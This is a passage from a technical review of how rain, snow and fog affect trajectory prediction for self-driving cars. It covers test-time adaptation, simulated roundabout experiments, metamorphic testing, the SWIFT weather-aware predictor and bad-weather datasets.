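which is greatest when $q$ is one half. The other signal checks an earlier plan. The model repeats its plan from the previous frame and compares the position it planned for the present, $\hat p$, with the vehicle's observed position, $p$. The penalty is the squared distance $\lVert\hat p-p\rVert^2$.

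At each frame, the method goes through these steps:

1. It calculates both penalties and proposes a small change to the parameters that would reduce their sum.
2. It limits the change so that no parameter moves more than 0.005 from a running average of its recent values.
3. It repeats the previous plan with the new parameters. If the planned position is now closer to the observed one, it keeps the change. Otherwise, it restores the old parameters.
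4. It updates the running average and makes the next plan.

The acceptance check in the third step was essential. In a test with random image noise, the full method reversed 35 per cent of the rise in UniAD's collision rate. Without the acceptance check, adaptation made the collision rate slightly worse than leaving the model unchanged. Using only the check on earlier plans as a signal reduced the plan error but increased collisions, while using only the confidence signal reduced collisions but hardly changed the plan error.

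In fog, adaptation reduced UniAD's plan error from 1.03 to 1.00 metres, removing a third of the error added by the fog. In snow, it reduced the error from 1.18 to 1.13 metres, removing about a fifth of the error added by the snow, and cut the collision rate from 0.97 to 0.84 per cent. Adaptation helped most with position noise, heading noise and blur, where the error fell from 1.68 to 1.25 metres and the collision rate from 1.30 to 0.32 per cent.

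Across all six models, the method recovered an average of 58 per cent of the added plan error in fog, 26 per cent in snow and 22 per cent in the combined condition. The fog average overstates the benefit because it gives equal weight to CoIRL-AD, for which the method recovered 91 per cent of a loss of about one centimetre. For collisions, the average recovery was 23, 20 and 30 per cent respectively. On a data-centre graphics processor, the adjustment took 47 milliseconds per frame for UniAD and less for the other models.

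These tests were open loop, which gives the method an advantage it would not have on the road. In a recording, a human driver determined the vehicle's position, so checking the previous plan against that position gives the method the correct answer one frame late. A self-driving car follows its own plan, so its position would largely agree with that plan even if the plan were bad.

The closed-loop evidence is limited to ten simulated routes with random image noise instead of weather. All five models tested drove better with adaptation, and TransFuser++ had collisions on four routes instead of seven. But SparseDriveV2 still had collisions on eight routes, and its driving score rose only from 41 to 45, compared with 83 on clean images. Where the researchers tried several settings, they reported the one with the best driving score.

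The same idea could suit forecasts of other road users better, because an oncoming car does not follow another vehicle's forecast of its path. A predictor could compare its last forecast with the car's next measured position and adjust itself. In fog, though, that measurement would come from the same impaired sensors, so the adaptation could fail. In Fang and colleagues' results, adaptation recovered none of UniAD's lost plan accuracy when the errors in the vehicle's own position and heading reached 4 metres and 10 degrees.

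## Weather tests in simulation and tests without a known right answer

Adding fog to a recording changes the sensor data but leaves every car on its original path. A traffic simulator can change the traffic too, so researchers can simulate the same roundabout in sun and in rain, with few cars or many. They also know every car's exact position, but the simulated drivers respond to rain only as someone has programmed them to.

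### Weather and traffic at a simulated roundabout

In *CARLA-Round*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) simulated a single-lane roundabout in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They ran every combination of five weather types and five traffic densities. The 25 scenarios produced 449 tracks, averaging 21 seconds each. In each scenario, they aimed to make a quarter of the drivers aggressive, half normal and a quarter cautious.

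They trained three simple predictors on 314 of the tracks and tested them on 68. An LSTM had an ADE of 0.51 metres. A graph network, which exchanges information between neighbouring cars, reached 0.44 metres. The best predictor combined a graph network with a GRU, a close relative of the LSTM, and reached 0.35 metres. The tables show how this predictor's error varied.

| Weather | Preset cut in speed | ADE |
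|---|---|---|
| Clear, noon | 0% | 0.28 m |
| Clear, sunset | 5% | 0.29 m |
| Wet road, noon | 8% | 0.31 m |
| Light rain | 12% | 0.34 m |
| Hard rain | 20% | 0.42 m |

| Traffic density | Vehicles per hour | ADE |
|---|---|---|
| Very sparse | 300 | 0.24 m |
| Sparse | 500 | 0.28 m |
| Medium | 1,000 | 0.33 m |
| Dense | 1,300 | 0.41 m |
| Very dense | 1,500 | 0.48 m |

The error was twice as large in very dense traffic as in very sparse traffic, which is plausible because cars in a busy roundabout often have to brake for one another. Hard rain raised the error by 50 per cent. The paper gives no prediction horizon, so these errors cannot be compared with those from other datasets.

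Sensor faults did not affect the rain result, because the predictor received positions accurate to within a centimetre in every kind of weather. The rain did not directly affect the simulated cars either. CARLA's *1st. World and client*, a page of the simulator's manual, says that weather changes "do not affect physics" and alter only what the cameras record. The simulated drivers do not use cameras. CARLA's *Traffic Manager* says that the software steers each car along a stored path and checks for collisions using the boxes around other vehicles.

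Weather therefore affected the tracks only through the preset speed reductions. Zhou and colleagues suggest that rain may have to exceed a certain intensity before it makes traffic much harder to predict. Their experiment cannot test this, because the "hard rain" setting only makes vehicles drive 20 per cent slower.

### Why slower traffic produced larger errors

Slower cars should be easier to predict. If every car followed the same route 20 per cent more slowly, each forecast would cover 20 per cent less distance. With the same relative error, the ADE would fall from 0.28 to about 0.22 metres. The measured ADE was 0.42 metres, nearly twice that.

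Crowding could explain part of the difference. A car at 80 per cent of its former speed takes 25 per cent longer to pass through the roundabout, so if cars arrive at the same rate, the roundabout holds about 25 per cent more of them at once. In the density results, a 30 per cent increase in traffic, from 1,000 to 1,300 vehicles per hour, raised the error by 24 per cent. Crowding on that scale would roughly cancel the benefit of the lower speeds, but it would not raise the error by half.

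The mix of drivers may also matter. Aggressive drivers go 20 per cent faster than the baseline speed and cautious ones 30 per cent slower, and the simulation subtracts the weather adjustment from both. In hard rain, an aggressive driver travels at the baseline speed and a cautious one at half of it. Their speeds differ by as much as in clear weather, but both take longer to get through the roundabout, so the faster car has more time to catch up with the slower one and brake.

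Another possible cause is the small test set. With 68 tracks, each weather type has only about 14, and each of the 25 scenarios has fewer than three. If individual cars' errors had a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, about as large as the average error, the difference between two groups of 14 would have a standard error of 0.11 metres. The measured difference between clear weather and hard rain is not much larger, at 0.14 metres. But the errors rise in the same order as the cuts in speed, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. Some effect is likely, but its size is very uncertain.

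The hard-rain test tracks may also have come from busier scenarios. Grouping the same cars by weather or by density should give the same overall average. Weighted by each condition's share of the full dataset, however, the weather results average at most 0.33 metres and the density results at least 0.37 metres. The test set probably had a different mix of conditions from the full dataset, so the comparison between weather types may partly reflect differences in traffic.

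Repeating each scenario many times with different random starting conditions would show how much of the increase is real. A more realistic rain setting would also change how the cars brake and how closely they follow one another. CARLA's *Python API reference* lists controls for the wheels' physical properties and the distance between vehicles, so researchers could vary these separately from speed.

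### Transfer to a real roundabout

Zhou and colleagues also tested their best predictor on rounD, a set of drone recordings of German roundabouts. On one real roundabout, its ADE was 0.312 metres, compared with 0.187 metres for a model trained on rounD. Training on simulated data made the error 67 per cent larger, but the predictor had clearly learned something about how cars move around a roundabout.

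The paper states that the simulation used 344 times less training data, which is rounD's 108,000 training samples divided by CARLA-Round's 314 training tracks. But rounD contains only 13,746 tracks in total, so its samples must be short pieces cut from longer tracks. If the simulated tracks were cut the same way, each would produce many samples, and the difference in data would be much smaller.

The predictor did better on the real roundabout than on its own simulated test set, where its ADE was 0.345 metres. The real traffic was therefore probably easier to predict, perhaps because it was less dense. The simulated drivers can also behave oddly. An earlier edition of CARLA's *Traffic Manager* warns that a car already in a roundabout may give way to one trying to enter. The rounD recordings have no weather labels, so the transfer test cannot show whether the simulated effect of rain matches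 reality.

### Metamorphic testing

Because one past can lead to several futures, a forecast that differs from what happened may still have been sensible. Metamorphic testing avoids this problem by comparing a program's outputs for two related inputs. The tester only needs to know how the two outputs should be related, not the correct output for either input.

Mirroring provides a simple example. If $m$ is the operation that swaps left and right, a predictor $M_\theta$ should satisfy

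$$M_\theta(mX)=m\,M_\theta(X).$$

A pedestrian who will probably turn left in the original scene should be just as likely to turn right in the mirrored one. If the forecasts do not match, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody knows which. This test needs care with cars, because mirroring a German street makes everyone drive on the left, and a predictor trained only on German traffic cannot be expected to treat the two scenes alike.

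*Metamorphic Testing of Multimodal Human Trajectory Prediction* (Spieker, Lazaar and colleagues, 2025) uses five such relations for pedestrian forecasts. Three mirror, rotate or rescale both the past track and the map, and the forecast should change in the same way. The other two change the map's labels, such as the type of ground, or add an obstacle. The tester then checks whether the probabilities shift as expected, for example away from a path that the obstacle blocks.

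Predictors return several possible paths, so the test has to compare two distributions. The study proposes two kinds of distance for this, Wasserstein and Hellinger. For two sets of $K$ paths, the Wasserstein distance pairs each path $y_i$ in one set with a path $y'_{\pi(i)}$ in the other, choosing the pairing $\pi$ with the smallest average distance:

$$W=\min_{\pi}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lVert y_i-y'_{\pi(i)}\rVert .$$

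The Hellinger distance compares the probabilities $p_j$ and $q_j$ that the two forecasts give to each outcome $j$:

$$H=\sqrt{1-\sum_j\sqrt{p_j\,q_j}} .$$

Suppose one forecast for the oncoming car at the junction has 14 of 20 paths going straight and 6 turning left, and another has 10 of each. The straight and left-turn endpoints are 10 metres apart. If we compare only endpoints, four paths have to move 10 metres to make the forecasts match, so the Wasserstein distance, averaged over all 20 paths, is 2 metres. The Hellinger distance is about 0.15. If the endpoints were 20 metres apart, the Wasserstein distance would double and the Hellinger distance would stay the same. The Wasserstein distance is usually more informative for a planner because it is measured in metres.

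### How often a predictor broke the relations

The 2025 study's abstract gives no violation rates, but a smaller experiment by the same researchers does. Spieker, Belmecheri and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Trajectory Prediction with Metamorphic Testing*, tested YNet, a popular pedestrian predictor, on drone recordings from Stanford University's campus. YNet draws its 20 paths at random, so even two forecasts from the same input differ. The test has to separate this ordinary variation from the effect of mirroring:

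1. Run YNet eight times on the original scene and calculate the Wasserstein distance between each pair of forecasts. This gives a normal range of variation.
2. Run YNet once on the mirrored scene.
3. Mirror the original forecasts and measure their distances from the new one.
4. Count a violation for each distance that a statistical test finds to be outside the normal range, with a 5 per cent significance level.

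The table gives the percentage of comparisons that broke each relation. Unlike the other columns, the last two require the true path. They give the percentage of comparisons in which the change significantly altered the ADE, either averaged over all 20 paths or for the best path only.

| Horizon and change | Wasserstein test | Average ADE | Best-of-20 ADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8 s, mirrored top to bottom or left to right | 61–62% | 65% | 26–27% |
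| 4.8 s, rescaled | 71% | 76% | 36% |
| 30 s, mirrored top to bottom or left to right | 34% | 37–38% | 39–43% |
| 30 s, rescaled | 44% | 48% | 41% |

YNet's violation rates were far above the roughly 5 per cent expected by chance, so it had evidently not learned that mirrored scenes are equivalent. The Wasserstein test gave similar rates to the average ADE without using the true path, which suggests that it could work on unlabelled recordings from a vehicle. At the shorter horizon, the best-of-20 ADE changed much less often, so scoring only the best of several predictions would have missed many of the changes.

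However, if YNet's repeated forecasts are nearly identical, the test can flag a change of a few centimetres as a violation, even though it is too small to affect any planner. At 30 seconds, YNet's forecasts vary more from run to run, so an equally large effect of mirroring is harder to detect. The lower violation rates at 30 seconds therefore do not show that YNet is more reliable at long horizons. Adding a minimum distance in metres to the test would separate important violations from trivial ones.

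Some relations are too easy to satisfy. If a predictor first rotates each scene to a fixed axis, it will almost automatically pass a test that rotates the whole scene, but an error in the road user's heading alone can still ruin its forecasts.

### Weather relations for driving systems

Most metamorphic tests of bad weather examine the self-driving car's own actions. A common relation is that adding rain to a camera image should hardly change the steering, because the road's path is the same. *Diverse Sequential Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Luu and colleagues, 2025) tested three neural networks that steer a car from camera images, using 75 relations, some of which varied the intensity of rain, snow or darkness. Among the relations that changed only the surroundings, those involving rain and complete darkness exposed the most failures.

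The number of failures depended heavily on how much deviation the test allowed. One network, Chauffeur, had an average failure rate of 37.8 per cent at a threshold of 0.01, 22.0 per cent at 0.02, 7.3 per cent at 0.05 and 0.4 per cent at 0.2. A failure rate therefore means little unless the study justifies its threshold.

Rain should change some outputs but not others. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes the relation that a self-driving car should slow down when sunshine turns to rain. Testers can use generative AI to produce the changed images or choose the relations. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) alters driving scenes with the image generator Stable Diffusion XL. In *AutoMT* (2025), a language model describes a scene's weather, road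 type and surroundings, and the system looks up suitable relations in a database.

### An illustrative relation for fog

A similar test could check forecasts of other road users in fog, though this example is an illustration and not a published test. The tester would take a clear-weather recording, add realistic fog to all the sensor data, and run the detector, tracker and predictor on both versions. Fog removes information, so forecasts from the foggy version should not be more certain on average.

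Let $X$ be the clear sensor data, $\tilde X$ the foggy version and $Y$ the road user's true future position. If the simulated fog depends only on $X$ and random noise, then along any one axis

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid\tilde X)\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y\mid X)\big].$$

The tester cannot observe these true variances, but can calculate the spread of the predicted positions. For the 70-to-30 choice at the junction, the standard deviation is 4.6 metres. If fog changes the predicted probabilities to 95 and 5 per cent, it falls to 2.2 metres. If fog consistently reduces the spread across scenes, the predictor is overconfident in fog, too uncertain in clear weather, or both.

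The relation would give false alarms in several situations:

- **Single scenes.** A clear view might show a car braking slightly, so that a good predictor gives even odds to going straight and turning. If fog hides the braking, the predictor may fall back on the fact that 90 per cent of drivers go straight at that junction. The spread then falls from 5 to 3 metres for a good reason, so the tester should judge the average over many scenes.
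- **Slower traffic.** A predictor that has learned that drivers slow down in fog may forecast shorter paths. Its forecasts then lie closer together in metres, even if it is no more certain about what each driver will do.
- **Missed road users.** Hidden distant cars can lower the average spread, just as they can lower the average displacement error. The tester should compare only road users detected in both versions and report the missed ones separately.

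The relation would also miss some failures. A predictor could use a false speed, predict the wrong position, and still pass if its spread were wide enough. A second relation could limit how far the average predicted position moves, with a tolerance based on the tracker's measured errors in fog.

### Searching for failing combinations

Testing every combination of weather and traffic takes too long. CARLA has separate settings for rain, fog, puddles, road wetness and wind, among others. With five levels for each of these and five traffic densities, there are 15,625 combinations. Running each one for a minute would take almost 11 days, even without varying the positions or speeds of the other cars.

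Search methods use the results of earlier simulations to choose the next ones. An evolutionary search might start with 50 random scenarios and score each by how close the self-driving car came to a collision. It keeps the most dangerous ones, changes their settings slightly and runs the new versions. If heavy rain produces a near miss with a cyclist, the next versions may have heavier rain, a faster cyclist or an extra car that blocks the view. With reinforcement learning, a program learns which changes to the surroundings tend to lead to failures. One such method, DeepQTest (2023), also uses real-world weather data, according to the paper title listed in the references of *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025).

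A search for failures can save time by focusing on near misses. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) describes Foresee, a tool that forecasts the self-driving car's possible future states during a simulation. When a forecast suggests a near miss, Foresee tries many small variations of that scenario. In CARLA, it exposed 129 per cent more failures than random testing and ran 2.5 times as fast. It exposed 38 per cent more failures than an earlier failure predictor and ran 1.4 times as fast. The experiment did not focus on weather, so these figures don't measure how often rain causes dangerous cases.

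A search can find only failures that the simulator can reproduce. CARLA's rain changes only the camera images, so a search over its rain settings can expose failures of camera perception, but not longer braking distances or LiDAR faults. A car that relies mainly on LiDAR might appear safe in every kind of simulated rain.

A collision does not show that a forecast was wrong, because the detector may have missed a car or the planner may have ignored a correct forecast. Rerunning the scenario with perfect tracks would help find the cause. If the collision still happens, the fault probably lies in the predictor or planner. To find prediction failures specifically, a search could look for the weather that most increases forecast error compared with the same traffic in clear conditions. The search would need limits on how extreme the weather can be, or it would choose fog too thick for any system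 to see through. Even then, the number of failures found would not show how common they are on real roads, because the search concentrates on dangerous cases.

### Generated weather and world models

A generative world model learns from recordings how scenes look and change, then produces new scenes, whereas CARLA's designers had to program each effect of rain. Waymo (2026) introduced one, the Waymo World Model, in February. It is adapted from Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model for generating interactive 3D environments, and produces both camera images and LiDAR data.

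Engineers can control the Waymo model by changing the self-driving car's actions, rearranging the road and other road users, or describing a change in words, such as making a sunny scene foggy, rainy or snowy. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what Waymo's sensors would have recorded. Waymo's examples include light snow on the Golden Gate Bridge and a flooded suburban street.

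For trajectory prediction, the model's most useful feature is that it can change the weather while keeping the rest of a scene the same. It can simulate the same rain in both the camera and LiDAR data, which many synthetic corruptions cannot do. It can also let the self-driving car take a different route from the recorded one. Engineers could therefore test whether a forecast error caused by rain leads to a dangerous manoeuvre.

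Generated weather that looks realistic may still produce unrealistic sensor measurements. Engineers could check whether generated fog removes as many LiDAR points from distant cars as real fog of the same density does, and whether drops on a lens persist from one image to the next.

The behaviour of generated traffic needs a separate check. If a model adds snow but leaves every car at its dry-road speed, a predictor trained on the result may learn to ignore the snow. If the model also slows the cars, the original labels no longer match their positions. The new speeds may be realistic, or they may just reflect what the model learned from videos of snowy roads.

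Waymo reports no figures for the model's effect on forecast accuracy. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) says the company wants to train on rare situations and expand to more places. Those aims are a reason to build such a model, but they don't show that it improves forecasts. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* presents the successor to Genie 3 as the company's most realistic world model yet and says that users can change the weather with a written instruction. This description covers the quality of the generated worlds but not their value for training predictors.

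Researchers could measure the benefit of generated rain by training two copies of a predictor on the same real recordings and adding the rain to only one copy's training data. They would then test both copies on real recordings made in rain, comparing their errors at each horizon and the number of road users each missed. A third copy, trained with simple image corruptions instead, would show whether the world model adds any benefit beyond what those corruptions provide.

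## Recordings of real traffic in rain and snow

Evidence of how people drive in rain and snow has to come from real roads, and roadside detectors and instrumented cars have supplied plenty of it. There is much less evidence on how well trajectory predictors perform in real rain and snow, and the most detailed comes from a single 15-kilometre route around Ithaca, New York.

### How drivers change in bad weather

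The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) collects measurements of how weather slows traffic. According to its *How Do Weather Events Affect Roads?*, average motorway speeds fall by 3 to 13 per cent in light rain or snow, 3 to 16 per cent in heavy rain and 5 to 40 per cent in heavy snow. On main roads with traffic lights, they fall by 10 to 25 per cent when the surface is wet and by 30 to 40 per cent in snow or slush. According to other FHWA figures, even rain of less than 0.1 millimetres an hour slows free-flowing traffic by 2 to 3.6 per cent.

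*Driver Performance and Behavior in Adverse Weather Conditions* (Ahmed, Ghasemzadeh and colleagues, 2018) compared the same drivers on the same routes in different weather, using data from a large US study that had fitted ordinary people's cars with cameras and radar. On seven motorway trips in heavy rain and light traffic, drivers averaged 85 kilometres per hour, compared with 101 on matching trips in clear weather. In rain, drivers slowed by about 33 per cent in Indiana and about 3 per cent in Washington State, although Indiana supplied only 1 per cent of the rain data.

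The researchers also measured the time gap to the vehicle in front. Each set of trips in the table compares the same driver in bad and clear weather.

| Weather | Sets of trips | Increase in time gap |
|---|---|---|
| Very light rain | 24 | 0.11 s |
| Light rain | 59 | 0.13 s |
| Moderate rain | 17 | 0.24 s |
| Heavy rain | 3 | 0.15 s |
| Snow | 4 | 1.64 s |
| Fog | 2 | 0.07 s |

The snow figure is based on four sets of trips, but it fits the range in *Parameter calibration method for car-following models under snowy weather conditions*, where average gaps grow from 1.5–2 seconds on dry roads to 2.5–4 seconds in snow. *Heavy Vehicle Following Behavior* (Hjelkrem, 2016) found a smaller effect, using data from a Norwegian roadside detector on 67,723 vehicles that were following another. For cars at night with no rain or snow falling, the difference between a dry and a snow-covered road was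 equivalent to the gap growing from 2.4 to about 2.7 seconds. The analysis left out vehicles more than 5 seconds behind the one in front, so it missed any driver who had dropped back further.

Fog may have the opposite effect, but the evidence is mixed. *Examining the effect of adverse weather on road transportation* describes a simulator study in which drivers reduced their following distance by 19 per cent in light fog and 33 per cent in dense fog. Slower driving explains part of this, because a driver who slows down but keeps the same time gap follows at a shorter distance. But FHWA puts the fall in motorway speed in low visibility at only 10 to 12 per cent. Another simulator study, which Hjelkrem's thesis reviews, found longer gaps in fog.

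Ahmed and colleagues found that drivers changed lanes less often in heavy rain but wandered more within their lane. The odds that the standard deviation of a car's sideways position exceeded 50 centimetres were 3.8 times as high as in clear weather (95 per cent confidence interval 1.3 to 11.3). Light rain had no detectable effect. The study measured lane position with camera software, so some of the apparent wandering may be measurement error caused by rain.

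In earlier Norwegian measurements cited in Hjelkrem's thesis, drivers approaching a bend slowed by 5 to 12 per cent on snow and 6 to 14 per cent on ice, not enough to offset the lost friction. Some drivers will therefore slide wide or overshoot, which rarely happens in recordings from dry roads.

### How these changes mislead a predictor

Lower speeds alone add little prediction error, because a car's track already shows that it is driving slowly. The larger errors come from what the driver does next.

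For example, a driver who approaches a stop line at 15 metres per second and brakes at 3 metres per second squared on a dry road starts braking 37.5 metres before the line. On snow, a careful driver who brakes half as hard has to start 75 metres before it. A forecast made at that moment and based on dry-road braking will place the car 9 metres too far ahead after five seconds, even if it gets the stopping point right. Once the early braking appears in the track, the predictor may misclassify it as preparation for a turn. Ahmed and colleagues found fewer decelerations above 0.3 g (about 3 metres per second squared) in heavy rain than on matching trips in clear weather, which is consistent with drivers braking more gently in bad weather.

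Bad weather can also lengthen the delay before traffic starts moving at a signal, by 5 to 50 per cent according to FHWA. If a driver waits 3 seconds and then accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, the car will have travelled 4 metres five seconds after the light changes. A forecast that assumes a dry-road delay of 2 seconds would put it at 9 metres. The longer delay can't be predicted from the car's past positions, because the car is standing still in both cases.

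Longer gaps cause errors when a predictor has learned that drivers close them. At 20 metres per second, the extra 1.64 seconds in snow is 33 metres. If the predictor forecasts that the driver will close half of that distance within eight seconds, but the driver keeps the gap, the forecast position will be 16 metres too far ahead.

Wandering can look like the start of a lane change. A sideways drift of 0.3 metres per second, extended over six seconds, moves a car 1.8 metres, about half a lane. When it snows, drivers steer around piled-up snow and may no longer follow the lane on the map. Methods that pull an uncertain forecast towards the lane's centre line, such as Yalamanchi and colleagues', would then pull it away from the car's real path.

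Most predictors cannot directly account for any of this. Shi and colleagues explain that standard predictors take tracks and maps as input and deliberately exclude camera images and LiDAR scans. The main sign of rain is then slow traffic, which could equally mean congestion. The survey by Abdel Madjid and colleagues opens with a diagram of influences on prediction that includes traffic rules, different kinds of road user, interaction, intention and multiple possible futures, but not weather.

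### A predictor that recognises the weather

In *SWIFT*, Xia, Nino and colleagues built a model that infers the weather from camera images and uses it to predict trajectories. They tested it on Ithaca365, a set of recordings of repeated drives along one route through rural, urban, campus and motorway areas.

SWIFT extends Trajectron++ and does not need a map. It works in five steps:

1. It summarises the road user's past track and the tracks of those nearby.
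2. It summarises the recent camera images, along with copies of them reduced to outlines, which show the shapes of the road and the vehicles.
3. A classifier uses the image summary to estimate whether the scene is sunny, rainy, snowy or at night.
4. The network assigns probabilities to 25 categories of intention, which it learns during training. They might correspond to turning or going straight on.
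5. A decoder produces a series of control inputs, such as acceleration, and a simple motion model converts them into a path that a vehicle could follow.

If $x$ is the input from the tracks and images, $w$ the weather, $z$ the intention and $y$ the future path, the forecast is

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_z p(y\mid x,z,w)\,p(z\mid x,w).$$

Weather therefore enters twice. It can make a manoeuvre less likely, and it can change how a driver carries it out.

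Ithaca365 has 40 annotated drives, of which 15 are sunny, 8 rainy, 8 at night and 9 snowy. Xia and colleagues used eight drives from each group, training on three quarters of each drive and testing on the rest. They compared SWIFT with four predictors that also work without a map. The table gives the final error in metres of the most likely path for SWIFT and the best two of the other predictors.

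| Predictor and horizon | Sun | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, 2 s | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Trajectron++, 3 s | 1.68 | 1.64 | 1.91 | 1.89 |
| Trajectron++, 4 s | 2.84 | 2.94 | 3.11 | 2.77 |
| AgentFormer, 2 s | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| AgentFormer, 3 s | 1.50 | 1.60 | 1.89 | 1.87 |
| AgentFormer, 4 s | 2.78 | 2.83 | 3.01 | 2.97 |
| SWIFT, 2 s | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
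| SWIFT, 3 s | 1.21 | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.39 |
| SWIFT, 4 s | 1.98 | 2.14 | 2.24 | 2.22 |

SWIFT was the most accurate in every condition. Its errors in rain and snow were lower than the other predictors' errors in sun.

### Rain and horizon together

In the table, lengthening the forecast increased Trajectron++'s error much more than rain did. Rain added 0.16 metres to the final error at two seconds (19 per cent) and 0.27 metres at four seconds (9 per cent). Extending the forecast from two to four seconds in sunshine added 2 metres, more than tripling the error. The effect of rain was much smaller than the 50 per cent increase that Zhou and colleagues found at their simulated roundabout.

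The error from rain can grow with the horizon even as the percentage falls. If that error is independent of the other errors, their squares add, and rain contributes about 0.54 metres at two seconds and 1.26 metres at four. These estimates are rough because FDE averages distances, not their squares. They suggest that the rain error slightly more than doubled when the horizon doubled, much as the position error from a wrong speed estimate would. The other errors grew faster, so the percentage fell. The test stopped at four seconds, so it doesn't show whether this pattern continues to eight.

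A few of the published figures look wrong. At four seconds, Trajectron++ has a lower final error in snow than in sun, although its ADE is higher in snow. The problem is clearer for S-LSTM, one of the weaker predictors, whose ADE in sunshine falls from 0.850 metres at three seconds to 0.725 at four. For both figures to be right, the error during the fourth second would have to average only 0.35 metres. But S-LSTM's final error was 2.08 metres at three seconds and 3.57 at four, so the ADE is probably a misprint. Results for the fourth comparison predictor, FQA, fail the same check in sun and at night. The results for Trajectron++, AgentFormer and SWIFT pass it.

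### Other explanations for the weather effect

Driving the same route every time keeps the roads constant, but not the traffic. FHWA reports that traffic on main roads can fall by 15 to 30 per cent in bad weather. With eight drives in each condition, a single traffic jam could noticeably change an average.

Slower driving may hide part of the effect of rain. By the same reasoning as for the simulated roundabout, driving 10 per cent slower would have cut Trajectron++'s four-second error from 2.84 to 2.56 metres. The measured error of 3.11 metres is 21 per cent above that. Xia and colleagues do not report speeds or traffic density for each kind of weather, so the true correction is unknown.

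The annotated tracks may also be less accurate in rain, which would make rain's effect on driving look larger than it is. In a constant-speed forecast fitted to one second of history at ten positions per second, about 0.16 metres of added noise in each position along each axis would produce the whole 0.54-metre rain error at two seconds. It would also produce about 0.97 metres of the 1.26-metre error at four seconds. Poorer tracks alone could therefore explain most of the rain effect. Driving cars with accurate satellite positioning along the same route would give reference tracks that do not depend on what the cameras and LiDAR could detect.

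The researchers do not say whether they reserved the same stretch of road for testing in every drive. If they did not, the predictors had trained on some of the test locations in other recordings, which would make all the errors smaller than on an unfamiliar road.

### What the weather label added

Xia and colleagues added SWIFT's parts one at a time to a version of Trajectron++. The table gives the final errors, in metres, before and after they added the weather label.

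| Version | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ without a map | 0.940 | 1.831 | 2.957 |
| With camera images | 0.840 | 1.632 | 2.657 |
| With camera images and weather label | 0.773 | 1.472 | 2.392 |
| Full SWIFT | 0.693 | 1.349 | 2.171 |

The weather label reduced the final error by 8 per cent at two seconds and by 10 per cent at three and four. It reduced the four-second ADE by 17 per cent, from 0.925 to 0.771 metres. But these figures combine all four conditions, so they do not show whether the label helped in rain and snow.

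The full model's results suggest that the benefit was similar in good and bad weather. At four seconds, SWIFT's final error was 30 per cent lower than Trajectron++'s in sun and 28 per cent lower in rain. Xia and colleagues describe SWIFT as robust because its ADE in rain and snow was only about 3 per cent above its average for all conditions, the smallest gap of any model, but that average already includes rain and snow. Bad weather affected SWIFT and Trajectron++ about equally. Compared with sun, four-second ADE in rain and snow was 14 per cent higher for SWIFT and 12 per cent higher for Trajectron++.

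The label might have helped indirectly, because learning to classify the weather could have taught the network to extract more useful information from the images. Giving the trained predictor a deliberately wrong label would test this. If the forecasts hardly changed, the label itself would be contributing little to them. The classifier was accurate enough for such a test, at 91 per cent in rain, 94 per cent in snow and 98 per cent in sun and at night, though it sometimes confused light rain or sleet with other conditions.

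### Which datasets cover bad weather

Measuring how weather affects prediction requires a dataset with several-second tracks of other road users, a weather label for each scene, and positions that stay accurate in bad weather. Few datasets have all three.

Most bad-weather datasets serve perception research. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) describes ACDC, which contains real images taken in bad conditions, and Foggy Cityscapes and RainCityscapes, which add artificial weather to clear images. *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2026) uses a small set of recordings from the research vehicle X-CAR, made for testing object detection. *CATS-V2V* (2025) covers difficult conditions for vehicles that share their sensor data. *Driver behaviour data linked with vehicle, weather, road surface, and daylight data* (Hjelkrem and Ryeng, 2016) provides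 311,908 vehicle passages from the Norwegian detector.

| Dataset | Weather information | Tracks for prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Ithaca365 | Sun, night, rain and snow on one route | Yes, 10 positions per second |
| nuScenes | Rain and night | Yes, 2 positions per second |
| Waymo Open Motion and Argoverse 2 | No weather label in the forecasting data | Yes, 10 positions per second |
| ACDC | Fog, rain, snow and night | No, separate images |
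| X-CAR recordings | Fog, rain, snow and several light levels on four kinds of route | No, labels for object detection |
| Norwegian detector | Precipitation, road surface and daylight | No, one measurement per vehicle |

nuScenes would be the easiest place to start, because researchers could calculate a predictor's errors separately for rainy and night scenes without making new recordings. Xia and colleagues tested SWIFT on nuScenes but reported only overall results. Such a comparison would have to allow for the dataset's loose definition of rain and its small size.

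The Norwegian data show how speeds and gaps change with the road surface. Developers cannot train a path predictor on these data, but they could use them to check whether a predictor's forecasts for snow have realistic speeds and gaps, and correct the predictor if they don't.

Publishers of the large datasets could add weather labels afterwards. Ahmed and colleagues identified rainy trips from weather-station records and windscreen-wiper speeds. They classed a trip as heavy rain if the wipers ran at the highest setting for more than three quarters of it. A self-driving fleet could record similar information at almost no cost.

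### Balancing the training data

Giving each kind of weather an equal share of the training data is one way to address the shortage of rain and snow. Xia and colleagues did this by leaving out seven sunny drives and one other from the 40 Ithaca drives. They did not also train their model on the unbalanced data, so their results do not show whether balancing helped.

Balancing can also make predictions worse if the predictor has no weather input. Suppose cars in a lane average 10 metres per second on dry days and 8 in snow. If snow makes up a tenth of the training data, the overall average is 9.8. If the data is split equally between dry days and snow, the average falls to 9. A predictor that relied on this average would underestimate dry-day speeds by 1 metre per second, an error of 8 metres after eight seconds. Balancing therefore makes more sense together with a weather input, so the predictor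 can learn a separate average for each condition.

### Describing the weather to a predictor

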